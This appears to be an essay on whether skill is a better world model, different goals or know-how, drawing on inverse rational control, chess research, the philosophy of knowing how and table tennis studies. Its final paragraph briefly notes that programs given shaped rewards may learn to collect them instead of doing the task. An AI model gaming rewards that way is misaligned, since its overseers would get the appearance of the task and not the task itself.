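*Inverse rational control* infers an animal's goal from its behaviour instead of assuming that the researcher already knows it. The method assumes that the animal chooses the best actions given its own beliefs and rewards, and finds the combination of the two that would make its behaviour most probable.

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) applies it to a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food comes and goes in each box, and a coloured light on the box is an unreliable sign of whether there is food inside. The animal gains 1 for food and 0.2 for resting between the boxes, but loses 0.3 for opening a box and 0.2 for each step it walks. Wu and colleagues also gave the animal some false beliefs. In one box, food appears with a probability of 0.15 in each time step, but the animal assumes 0.20, so it expects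 the box to refill after five steps on average when it actually takes nearly seven.

An observer who assumed this animal's beliefs were true might see it return too early and conclude that it hardly minds walking. Wu and colleagues instead estimate the animal's beliefs and its aversion to each action together. Their program alternates between estimating what the animal probably believed at each moment and adjusting the assumed beliefs and aversions to make its actions more likely. They report that the program recovered both the internal model and the rewards.

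In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) extend the approach to continuous movement and to cases where the observer can't see what the animal sensed. They train neural networks to perform well under every combination of beliefs and rewards in a large family, then search for the combination that best matches the animal's behaviour. They call this behaviour "rational but not optimal", which is a fair summary of the world-model view of skill.

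These successes are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any reward function fits any behaviour, because the methods assume most of what that result leaves open. They assume that the animal acts rationally on its beliefs, apart from a little noise, and that it knows the task's structure and is wrong only about some of its parameters. The researchers programmed their simulated animals to meet these conditions, but a real animal might not meet them. Reddy and colleagues tested another method of estimating rewards and beliefs together on their own simulated players. It did better than chance but much worse than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known goals.

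### What chess masters have stored

A chess player who knows the rules can't be wrong about how the game works in the way a Lunar Lander player can be wrong about gravity. So if chess masters have a better world model, it has to contain something besides the rules.

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found little difference between chess grandmasters and strong amateurs in how far ahead they searched. To find what else set them apart, he showed players an unfamiliar position for two to fifteen seconds and asked them to reconstruct it (published in English in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1965). The best players got nearly everything right, and the weakest about half.

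In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a master, a good club player and a beginner. After looking for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, the master could put back about 16 pieces, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, so he evidently didn't just have a better memory. The players put pieces back in bursts, with pauses of more than two seconds in between, and the pieces in a burst tended to stand close together, defend each other or share a colour. Chase and Simon called these familiar groups *chunks*. They suggested that a master who recognises a chunk may also remember a promising move that goes with it, which would connect his memory to his play. In the same year, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a master knows between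 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

Later work corrected parts of this account. Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed the experiments with random positions in 1996 and found that stronger players usually remember them slightly better, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by accident. Giovanni Sala and Gobet confirmed this in a 2017 meta-analysis of several fields of expertise, finding an average correlation of 0.41 between skill and memory for random material. When Gobet and Simon repeated the original chunking experiments on a computer in 1998, they found the same two-second pauses, but their masters used considerably larger chunks than the master tested in 1973. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) instead identified chunks by having people recall the same positions repeatedly, and found that the largest chunks were bigger in players with higher ratings.

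It is less clear how much of a master's strength comes from these patterns. People who play a lot of chess will remember positions well whether or not the memories help them play. In 1982 Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds showed players scrambled positions, which strong and weak players recalled about equally well, and then asked them to choose a move. The stronger players still chose better moves. Familiar patterns can't fully explain this result, although the stronger players may still have had broader knowledge of chess, such as when a king is in danger.

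### Ignorance of what follows from the rules

A perfect reasoner could deduce from the rules everything a master knows through his chunks. So it isn't obvious that a beginner who knows the rules, but not what follows from them, has a worse world model than a master.

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in trying to define knowledge. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed, roughly, that a person knows something if it is true in every situation she can't rule out. A beginner who knows the rules of chess has ruled out every situation in which they don't hold. In all the situations that remain, a certain knight sacrifice leads to mate in four, because the rules guarantee it. So by Hintikka's definition she knows about the mate and everything else that follows from the rules, a problem called *logical omniscience*.

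There are several ways to avoid this conclusion, and they explain the beginner's fault differently. In Konolige's model, she has the same basic beliefs as the master but doesn't draw all the conclusions that follow from them, so she is a poor reasoner. Hintikka later suggested admitting "impossible possible worlds", situations that contain a contradiction the person hasn't noticed. The beginner may then fail to rule out a situation in which the rules hold and the sacrifice doesn't work. On this account she has a poor picture of chess, because she considers too many things possible. Both accounts fit the same beginner, and her play may give no reason to prefer one over the other.

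Theories of probability have the same problem. The usual axioms require anyone who is certain of the rules to give probability 1 to everything that follows from them. Leonard Savage, whose theorem about choices among gambles relies on such probabilities, admitted that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to satisfy his theory. The statistician I. J. Good proposed *dynamic probabilities*, which can change through thinking alone. In a chess position where White can force a win, a beginner might give White a 50 per cent chance and a master 90 per cent. Both are guessing at something the rules already settle, but the master's guess is more accurate, and one could measure the difference over many positions.

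This seems a good reason to count such estimates as beliefs about the world. Like a driver's expectations about ice, they are predictions of what one's actions will lead to, and a player can have them wrong for twenty years. (The five-part division puts them under evaluation, but an evaluation is itself a belief about where a position leads.) The drawback is that the world-model view then becomes more plausible for chess because it includes a lot of what others would call reasoning. Someone who says that a beginner has a less accurate model and someone who says that she computes less could agree about every fact and still think they were arguing. They really disagree only if they predict different things, for example about whether she would find the mate with more time.

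In chess, the one thing even a perfect reasoner still has to learn is how her opponent will play, because the rules don't determine whether he will notice a trap. A beginner who sets an obvious trap, hoping her opponent will miss it, may have calculated the line correctly but be badly wrong about him, which is an ordinary false belief about the world.

### What an agent with many goals must have learned

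The research discussed so far infers a player's beliefs from her mistakes. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead ask what an agent must have learned to succeed.

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that receives a goal and then acts on it. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. They assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and see which action it chooses can work out approximately how its environment behaves, without looking inside the agent.

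Suppose a robot's gripper lifts a cup 70 per cent of the time and an observer wants to estimate this rate. The observer gives the robot a choice of two goals: press the left button and then lift the cup at most r times in ten identical attempts, or press the right button and then lift it more than r times. A capable robot chooses the likelier goal. The chance of at most six successes is about 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is about 0.62, so the robot presses the right button when r is six and the left when r is seven. If the robot always chooses the likelier goal, the observer can infer from this switch that the gripper works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. More attempts would narrow the range.

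If P is the true probability of some transition, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 0.2 of P if the agent does as well as possible on goals of depth 11. It is guaranteed to be within 0.03 if the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001. An agent therefore needs an accurate model to perform even this well on long sequences of steps, though it often fails.

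The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent also has to see the full state and choose without randomness. Some of these conditions are unnecessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and don't see the full state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over the test goals. In an earlier experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues had similarly recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals.

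One exception matters for judging weak players. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action, its behaviour puts no limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

The theorem shows that a sufficiently capable agent has learned an accurate model, but an incapable agent may have learned one too. Richens and colleagues say that an agent with a good world model could fail the competence test because of planning errors, in which case their procedure might miss that model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports evidence that an agent's performance is related to the accuracy of the model one can extract from its estimates of how good actions are. This gives the world-model view some support, but it doesn't show that every weak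 agent has a bad model.

### A player with one goal

Chess fits some of these assumptions badly. Captured pieces never return, so a player can't get from every position to every other unless a long series of games is treated as a single environment. The procedure also recovers less than a coach would want. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean the probabilities of what happens immediately after each action, which in chess consist of the rules and the opponent's next reply. A beginner already knows the rules but fails to see consequences many moves later, which the theorem doesn't cover.

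The more basic problem is that a chess player usually has one goal. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out, the observer works out an agent's world model by giving it different tasks and seeing how its behaviour changes. If a player is only ever trying to win, the observer has no other tasks to compare. The observer could ask her to pursue other goals, such as losing as quickly as possible or getting a knight to a particular corner. A strong player would probably do well at these too, which would be better evidence of a general understanding of chess than her wins are.

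Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate that an observer who initially knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions gains exactly n log m bits of information about it by learning which policy is optimal for one reward function. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities. The amount is the same for any reward function that doesn't value all states equally, so a player who is perfect at losing reveals as much about the environment as one who is perfect at winning. No one plays chess optimally, however, and the calculation applies only to optimal policies.

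A player with one goal can also succeed while being wrong about whatever doesn't affect that goal. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that don't affect its goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents in complex environments often succeed with a completely wrong model of the parts that don't matter to them, and proposes certifying an agent's model one transition at a time. A chess prodigy who is unsure of the fifty-move rule can beat an arbiter who knows the whole rulebook, because the prodigy has a more accurate model of the positions that come up in their game.

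## Whether skill is knowledge of facts

Two tennis players, Vera and Nina, both want to win their matches, but Vera serves much better. If skill consists only of true beliefs, then Vera knows some facts about serving that Nina doesn't, and Nina would serve just as well if she learned them. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought this was obviously wrong, and argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) that no truths would make a stupid player clever as soon as he learned them.

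Ryle distinguished *knowing that* something is the case, for example that a serve must land in the service box, from *knowing how* to do something, such as serve. *Intellectualism* is the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On this view, even a difference in tennis technique could be a difference in what the players know about the world. Ryle rejected this view, and if he is right, Nina could share all of Vera's beliefs and goals and still serve worse.

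### Ryle's regress

Ryle attacked a doctrine he called the "intellectualist legend". Kremer, in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, quotes his description of it, roughly that practical activities are intelligent only because people consider propositions in their heads while doing them. Ryle located the intelligence in the activity itself. His example in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is a clown who trips and tumbles much as a clumsy person does, but on purpose, after a lot of rehearsal and at the right moment.

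His best-known objection to the legend is that it leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several versions, and the simplest goes like this for a serve:

1. When Vera serves, she uses her knowledge of how to serve.
2. Suppose that this knowledge consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use her knowledge of a fact, Vera must consider that fact.
4. Considering a fact is also something she does, so, as in step 1, she must use her knowledge of how to consider it.
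5. By step 2, that knowledge consists in knowing a second fact, which by step 3 she must also consider.
6. The second fact requires a third, and so on, so she never gets to hit the ball.

Vera does hit the ball, so one of the assumptions must be false. Ryle rejected step 2, but intellectualists can reject step 3 instead. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that when people leave a room, they use their knowledge that turning the doorknob and pushing will open the door, without thinking about that fact. Vera can likewise use her knowledge that the ball should go up slightly in front of her without thinking about it. Intellectualists also limit step 1 to intentional actions, since someone who trips by accident isn't using her knowledge of how to trip. Step 4 then doesn't follow when a fact comes to mind without anyone intending to consider it.

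Weatherson (2017) gives a later version of the regress that doesn't require Vera to consider anything. Suppose she knows that her opponent has a weak backhand and that the sun is in his eyes. She can be more or less intelligent about which fact she acts on. If acting on the right one takes know-how, and know-how is more knowledge of facts, the regress starts again. Intellectualists can reply that her choice is merely evidence of her know-how, and that no further knowledge has to guide it. That stops the regress, but they still need another explanation of why Vera picks the right fact more often than Nina does.

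Ryle's original regress argument still works against the view that every intelligent act needs a separate act of thinking before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that this view was his target, and that one can't reinterpret the argument as an attack on the view that mental *states* of grasping propositions make an action intelligent. So the argument leaves open whether Vera's advantage consists of facts that she knows but doesn't think about.

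### Knowing a way to serve

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism with an argument from grammar. "Nina knows where the club is" means that she knows a fact that answers "Where is the club?". "Nina knows how to serve" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows a fact that answers "How could I serve?". One answer is enough, just as a cook can know how to make pasta while knowing only one recipe. On this account, Nina knows how to serve if there is some way of serving that she knows is a way for her to serve. In *Know How* (2011), Stanley accepts the consequence that people who learned to swim did so by learning facts about swimming.

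Other languages make the grammatical argument less convincing. French and Italian speakers can say that someone "knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowledge that never introduces a question. Intellectualists reply that if these sentences are correct translations of the English ones, they must be true in the same circumstances. In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) criticized the whole approach, writing that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously.

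The more serious difficulty is that knowing the facts doesn't seem to be enough for skill. Suppose a coach points at Vera as she serves and tells Nina, "You could serve that way too." Nina believes him, and he is right, so she now knows that this way of serving is a way for her to serve. But her next ball still goes into the net.

Stanley and Williamson answer that Nina must also grasp the fact under a *practical mode of presentation*, which means thinking of that way of serving in the way someone who can use it does. They compare this with thinking of oneself as "I". If Nina watches a video of a player stepping over the baseline before hitting the ball, she may know that this player is breaking the rules without realising that she is the player. She starts standing further back only when she thinks "I am doing that", although in a sense she already knew the fact. According to Rusu's *Practical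 Modes of Presentation* (2025), their whole case rests on this comparison, and they admitted that giving an account of practical modes was "quite a substantial philosophical task".

Critics suspect that the practical mode is just know-how under another name, and Glick's *Practical modes of presentation* (2015) argues that it doesn't adequately solve the problem. Stanley later tried to do without the practical mode by distinguishing two meanings of "could". On this account, the coach may have told Nina only how she could serve after training, while she needs to know how she could serve in her present physical state. Glick also gives a counterexample to this, in which a skilled swimmer forgets how she swims. In a tennis version, Vera's body is unchanged but she has forgotten how she serves, and someone shows her a recording of her serve from the day before. She learns how she can serve in her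 present state, but she still doesn't know how to serve in the sense that matters.

Carlotta Pavese has done the most to explain what a practical mode could be. She compares it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations a particular machine can execute and specifies how to combine them. To represent a serve practically, Nina would have to break it into instructions she can carry out. Vera might be able to follow "Throw the ball up so that it would land a foot inside the baseline" as a single instruction, but Nina can understand every word of it and still throw the ball somewhere else.

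This makes the idea less obscure, but it also means that nobody can represent a serve practically without being able to serve. An intellectualist who accepts Pavese's account can say that Vera knows something Nina doesn't, and Ryle could say that Vera has an ability Nina lacks. They would be describing much the same thing. What Vera has is also different from a better world model in the ordinary sense. Nina might predict perfectly where the ball would go for every possible swing of the racket and still be unable to produce the swing she wants.

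### Amnesia and motor learning

Many neuroscientists thought that the case of a patient known as H.M. had settled whether skill is knowledge of facts. Surgeons had removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy, and afterwards he quickly forgot new events. In a study published in 1962, the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, even though he didn't remember doing the task on earlier days. He seemed to be acquiring a skill without retaining any facts about it.

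Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that H.M. received spoken instructions each time. They also describe a study by Roy and Park (2010), who gave patients with amnesia unfamiliar tools that they could learn to use only by being told how. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but the patients needed instructions every day before they could do anything with the tools. Stanley and Krakauer remark that a tennis match wouldn't get very far if someone had to keep telling a player what a racket is.

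Stanley and Krakauer conclude that skill has two components. One is knowledge of what to do, including how to begin and when to switch to a different stroke. The other is *motor acuity*, the precision and smoothness that movements gain with practice, which they compare to getting better at judging the angle of a line. They think that H.M., an amnesic patient who got better at mirror drawing, improved only in acuity, and that acuity may not require knowledge of facts. They add that adapting to a mirror is a poor example of a skill, because healthy people adapt even when doing so goes against their intentions.

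The case of H.M. therefore doesn't show that skill is independent of facts. But it doesn't support reducing skill to facts either, because something in H.M. improved without his knowing about it. Roy and Park's patients had to hear every morning what a tool was for and how to use it. Nina learned the equivalent in her first tennis lesson, so such facts can't explain why Vera serves better. Stanley and Krakauer predict that healthy people will outperform such patients by noticing, for example, that a certain posture works better. *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport* (Toner, 2014) supports their view with evidence that elite athletes use factual knowledge to correct faulty movements in training and to plan before they perform.

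A player can know such facts without being able to put them into words. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights left-handers but can swing his fists and say, "This is how you do it." Vera could demonstrate her serve in the same way. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks knowledge of facts must be verbal, though what she knows is harder to check if she can only demonstrate it.

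### Knowledge without ability

If Vera injured her shoulder and could never serve again, she might still know how to serve and make an excellent coach. Early intellectualists used similar cases, such as a pianist who loses her arms, to argue that knowing how to do something doesn't require being able to do it. Their opponents distinguish the pianist's general ability to play, which she may keep, from her ability to play in her present circumstances. A review of Stanley's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that many philosophers may have confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it.

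A person can also have the ability without the knowledge. In an example by Katherine Hawley (2003), Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she absentmindedly taps the packet. Susie reliably annoys him, but almost everyone agrees that she doesn't know how to annoy him. Similarly, Nina might win points because of her odd rhythm while believing that her spin was troubling her opponents, in which case she would know less than her results suggest.

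Uses of the word "skill" also differ on whether strength counts. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, compare two weightlifters with the same technique, one of whom can lift 100 pounds and the other 150. They say that the two are equally skilled, because only brute strength separates them. Anyone who measures skill by results, as an Elo rating does, has to say that the second lifter is more skilled. If Vera serves better only because she is four inches taller, she is more skilled only when skill is measured by results, and the difference has nothing to do with what either player knows or wants.

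### Skill as a disposition to know

An expert can respond well to situations she has never met before, and it is hard to see how facts learned in advance could account for this. Stanley and Williamson's later theory is designed to explain it. They now take skill at something to be a disposition to form the knowledge needed to guide it at the moment of acting, rather than a set of facts the player already knows. Vera's skill leads her to know that she should serve wide now, to this opponent, in this wind, and a minute later it leads her to know something else.

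The theory fits research on how experts anticipate. In cricket the ball can reach 160 kilometres an hour, and advanced batsmen judge its path partly from the movement of the bowler's arm before he releases it. Novices pick up less of this information than skilled players do, and skilled players differ from elite ones. Researchers have found similar differences in tennis, where a good returner can often tell from the server's movements where the ball will land. A returner who reads the server better than another has a more accurate world model during the serve, even if both would have given identical answers on a written test beforehand.

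Intellectualists can also reply to Ryle's argument from degrees. Ryle pointed out that people learn a fact relatively suddenly but acquire a skill gradually, and that nobody talks of partly knowing a fact, whereas dispositions do come in degrees. Stanley and Williamson say that a player can improve by learning the relevant facts sooner, learning more of them, or getting better information. Pavese replies that people can also know part of an answer, or a better answer than someone else. For example, one guest may know part of the answer to the question of who came to a party and another may know all of it, and both have knowledge of facts.

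These replies show that knowledge can grow gradually, but not that every gradual improvement is a growth in knowledge. Suppose Nina's throws used to scatter over 30 centimetres and now scatter over 10. Stanley and Krakauer can attribute this to motor acuity. Someone who thinks all skill is knowledge has to say that she now has a better practical answer to the question of how to throw the ball, and it is hard to say what that adds to the observation that she throws more accurately.

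### Control during the stroke

A gust of wind moves the ball after Vera has thrown it up, and she adjusts her swing by a few centimetres without noticing. Ellen Fridland argues that skill requires this kind of control and that knowledge of facts can't fully explain it. The adjustment seems intelligent because, unlike a reflex such as pulling a hand back from a flame, it serves Vera's plan for the point and has improved through years of practice. But she may not know any proposition that guides it. In Fridland's account, a skill turns intentions into actions through several control structures. Knowledge of facts is one of them and is needed for strategy, but skill also depends heavily on attention and motor control.

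Intellectualists have two replies. The first is that a person controls an action only if she knows what she is doing, and that she knows this because she knows how to do it. This seems right for the serve as a whole, but less so for the last few centimetres of the swing. The second, from Pavese, is that the motor system has its own practical representations, which don't involve concepts. That may well be true, but such representations are very different from the facts that Ryle said would not make a stupid player clever.

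Some players have false beliefs about what they are doing. People catching a ball think they watch it all the way, but their eyes jump ahead of it. Robert Stalnaker's notion of belief allows intellectualists to say that these people also have a true belief about how to catch the ball. For Stalnaker, believing something means, roughly, being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The program in the Lunar Lander study attributed beliefs to people in much the same way. But if acting successfully is enough to show that a player has the relevant belief, it is no longer surprising that better players have better beliefs.

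### Experts who act without deliberating

Hubert Dreyfus rejected intellectualism because of what expert performance feels like. In the model of learning he developed with his brother Stuart, a beginner follows rules, a proficient player sees what she needs to achieve but must still decide how, and an expert sees both at once. Dreyfus compared the rules to training wheels on a bicycle. He thought it as silly to suppose that an expert still follows them unconsciously as to suppose that a cyclist who has taken off her training wheels still has invisible ones.

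People who choke under pressure seem to support him. A common explanation is that anxiety makes them pay attention to movements that would go smoothly without it. If Vera starts to think about her elbow at match point, she may double-fault.

Stanley and Williamson reply that Dreyfus assumes reasons must be general rules. "He is standing too far to the left" isn't a general rule, but it can be Vera's reason for serving to the right. Barbara Montero disputes the evidence from choking and argues that experts can think consciously about what they are doing while they do it. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain (2016) propose that skilled action combines automatic and deliberately controlled processes, and that this explains how experts stay flexible in complex situations. On their view, Vera might choose the direction of her serve deliberately and leave most of the movement to habit.

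The mesh theory seems the most plausible of these because it can account for both her tactics and how she moves her elbow. In any case, the feeling of acting without thought is weak evidence against intellectualism, because Ginet's man also opens the door without deliberating, yet he certainly knows that turning the knob will open it.

### Two players with the same goal

Suppose a machine hit each serve with exactly the direction, speed and spin the player asked for. If Vera still won more points than Nina, the remaining difference would probably come from what each knew, or could find out in time, about where to serve. Any part of the gap that disappeared would have been due to strength and control of the body.

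Ryle would call that second part an ability that no list of beliefs captures, and Dreyfus would say the same of most of the first part too. Stanley and Krakauer would expect the gap to shrink without closing, because they think skill requires both knowledge and acuity. Fridland, who gives facts a role in strategy, would expect the same. Pavese could insist that even the part that disappeared was a difference in practical knowledge, but she would agree that Nina couldn't acquire it just by listening to Vera. Williams (2007), in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, concludes that only some know-how consists in knowledge of facts, which is a reasonable view to take of Vera's serve.

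Chess players don't need such a machine, because almost anyone can put a piece on the square she chooses. If Nina learns that a knight sacrifice leads to mate in four, she can play the first move as well as a grandmaster. Ryle's claim about the stupid player is false of chess in principle, because someone who knew the best move in every position, and could recall it when she needed it, would play perfectly. Nobody could memorize all those facts, so a player has to work out most of them during the game, in limited time.

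## Skill as a different set of goals

Checkmate is usually too far off to help a player choose a move. Twenty moves before the end, she can't tell which of her thirty legal moves lead to checkmate, so she aims at something nearer, like winning a piece. Her opponent has the same problem and may pick a different target. If his target leads to checkmate more often than hers, he will win more games, even though both want to win and know the rules.

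The different immediate aims of weak and strong chess players are a better argument for a difference in goals than the suggestion that weak players are bored or don't mind losing. Novices tend to try to capture pieces. A master in the same position may spend three moves restricting a bishop that he never intends to capture, because an opponent whose bishop can't move is in effect playing a piece short. Both would say they were trying to win, but their immediate aims explain why one moved a knight and the other a pawn. Someone who knew those aims could predict the next few moves much better than someone who knew only the final goal.

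### What a table tennis expert aims for

A player with an exact model of table tennis might need no goal except winning the rally. Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) thought it unclear whether people play like that or learn subgoals that lead to winning. So in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they tried to infer which features of a stroke a winning player favours.

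Eight people took part, five who rarely played and three from a table tennis club. One of the club players was the opponent for the other seven, who each played him three times: once cooperatively, keeping the ball going for ten minutes, once competitively while he returned the ball "nicely", and once with both sides trying to win. Cameras tracked the ball and the players' upper bodies. The racket surfaces didn't allow spin, which is hard to record. Only one of the seven beat the opponent in the fully competitive game, winning 41 of 75 rallies, and he became the study's expert.

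The reward function was a weighted sum of features such as where the ball bounced, its direction and speed, how far it landed from the opponent's racket, which way the opponent was moving, and whether the player won or lost the rally. Inverse reinforcement learning normally simulates a player with provisional weights, but two people playing table tennis are very hard to simulate. Muelling and colleagues instead searched for weights under which the expert's recorded strokes scored higher than everyone else's. They tried three methods and tested the weights from each on players and rallies they had not used to find them.

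The table shows the results of the method that compared players in similar situations. The gap is the expert's reward per stroke minus the player's, excluding the reward for winning or losing the rally.

| Player | Gap from the expert | Points won and lost in the competitive game |
|---|---|---|
| Naive 1 | 1.16 | 13–33 |
| Naive 2 | 0.07 | 17–33 |
| Naive 3 | 1.24 | 10–33 |
| Naive 4 | 0.86 | 5–33 |
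| Naive 5 | 0.71 | 17–33 |
| Skilled 1 | 0.33 | 20–33 |
| The expert, cooperating | 0.50 | – |

The expert hit the ball sharply across to the opponent's backhand corner, pulling him to his left, and then played to the other side, away from his racket. The expert differed significantly from the others in the direction of the ball (p = 0.018) and in its sideways distance from the opponent's racket (p = 0.044), but not quite in its speed (p = 0.07). Naive 2 and Skilled 1 also favoured the backhand corner, though less sharply, and they didn't then play to the other side.

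The researchers chose weights that favoured the expert's play, then measured how well the novices' strokes scored by those weights. They never estimated what the novices wanted, so the results don't show that the expert wanted the far corner and the novices didn't. Winning the rally had the largest weight in every version, but the comparison leaves it out, so the gaps in score aren't evidence of a difference in final goals.

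The study also treats where the ball landed as where the player aimed. A novice who aims for the backhand corner and hits the middle of the table will appear to prefer the middle. Naive 2 scored almost as high as the expert but lost heavily. Muelling and colleagues suggest that he chose his strokes on the expert's principles but executed them badly, though they acknowledge that features they didn't include might distinguish the two players. Skilled 1 returned the ball reliably but seems to have chosen less effective strokes when he couldn't use spin.

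Another problem is that the model assumes players have "perfect knowledge" of the environment and leaves out their beliefs about spin or the opponent's strategy. A novice who hasn't noticed that this opponent has a weak backhand will therefore seem to like the corner less. Muelling and colleagues admit that the assumption may be too strong and propose modeling players' uncertain beliefs as a next step.

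In the cooperative game (the last row of the table), the expert's goal changed to keeping the rally going, and his score fell by 0.50. That drop is larger than the gap for Skilled 1 and smaller than the gap for Naive 5. A known change of goal and a difference in skill therefore produce gaps of similar size, so we can't tell from the size of a gap which one caused it.

*Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) presents a method that infers both a reward for the task all the demonstrators share and a separate reward for each demonstrator's strategy. A robot learned three table tennis strategies from human demonstrations and returned 90 per cent of balls with the best one, topspin. The shared reward was higher for successful returns than for unsuccessful ones. These results fit the idea of one final goal with several sets of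 instrumental goals, but the researchers built that structure into the method. A player who uses topspin also isn't necessarily more skilled than one who prefers another stroke.

### What players take themselves to be doing

A beginner and an expert may also think of the same stroke differently. In the 1980s the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed *action identification theory*, which starts from the fact that any action can be described in many ways. A table tennis player may, in one movement, be tilting her racket, returning a serve and pinning her opponent in his backhand corner. The lower-level descriptions are about how she acts, and the higher-level ones are about why. According to the theory, people tend towards higher-level descriptions but drop to a lower level when they can't keep the action going. A beginner therefore thinks about the angle of her racket,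 and starts to think about the corner once practice has made the angle easy.

Vallacher and Wegner also argued that competition, audiences and rewards keep people thinking about their actions in higher-level terms, such as showing how good they are. This does little harm to people who find the action easy, but those who find it difficult do better to think about the details. If this is right, a coach who gives a beginner the master's aims may make the beginner play worse.

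Pacherie (2008) developed a philosophical account with a similar structure, which Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) revisited in *Intentions*. The account has three levels of intention. A *distal* intention is a plan made in advance, such as to attack the opponent's backhand in the next game. A *proximal* intention fits the plan to the present situation, using what the player sees and the movements she remembers being able to make. A *motor* intention turns what she perceives into a detailed movement, unconsciously and without concepts. On an account like this, practice can move part of an action down a level. A beginner has to intend the tilt of the racket at the proximal level, while an expert intends only to hit the corner and leaves the tilt to a motor intention.

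In *Motor Intentions*, Brozzo argues that some of Pacherie's motor intentions violate the constraints that intentions should meet, and identifies a narrower set that meets them. If Brozzo is right, an expert may no longer intend some details of a stroke that a beginner has to intend.

Experts and novices plausibly pursue different goals while they play, but in both accounts the difference comes from practice. The expert can aim at the corner because she no longer has to think about the racket, so her higher aim is at least partly an effect of her skill. That aim could then improve her play further, because she can focus on her opponent instead.

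### Whether an evaluation is a belief or a desire

A chess player who says "open files are good" might be predicting that players whose rooks stand on open files win more often, or she might be stating a preference for positions with open files. A large enough collection of games could refute only the prediction.

There is a simple argument that a chess player can value an open file solely because she expects it to help her win. Suppose she thinks that opening a file will raise her chance of winning from 50 to 54 per cent, and she values a win at 1 and anything else at 0. Opening the file is then worth 0.04 to her. That number follows from her wish to win and her belief about the file, so a separate desire for open files isn't needed to explain it. If she discovers that the file is useless in this position, its value to her falls to zero, and she doesn't feel that she has given anything up.

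A separate desire for open files would also make her choose badly. If she valued an open file at 0.03 for its own sake, she would prefer a 52 per cent chance of winning with an open file to a 54 per cent chance without one, because 0.52 + 0.03 is more than 0.54. Most players would call this a mistake, which suggests that when they say they want an open file, they mean they expect it to help them win. On this argument, an instrumental desire is just a final desire plus beliefs about what serves it.

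The argument works less well for habits. Suppose a player's first coach taught her to castle early to get her king out of the centre while the queens were on the board. Years later, the queens are traded on move eight of one of her games. Her king would now be more useful in the centre, where it could help in the endgame, but she castles anyway. If asked, she says correctly that castling doesn't help here, and she wouldn't give up any chance of winning for the pleasure of castling. She still aims to castle early without the belief that produced this aim, but castling hasn't become a final goal for her.

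People seem to store some of their aims separately from the reasons for them, since nobody has time to work out every aim again on every move. Two players could then share a final goal and give the same answers to every question about chess, yet play differently because they have stored different aims. This would explain why a player castles too often even though she denies, when asked, that castling is good, and why she needs drill more than information. She might still believe at some level that castling is good, but the only evidence for that belief is that she castles. Her castling could also be a slip, which is a reasonable explanation if it happens once but much less so if she does it every week.

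### Extra rewards that leave the best play unchanged

AI researchers often give learning programs intermediate goals, because a program rewarded only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to learn which actions lead to the reward. Adding rewards for progress is called *reward shaping*. However, the program may learn to collect the extra rewards instead of doing the task.

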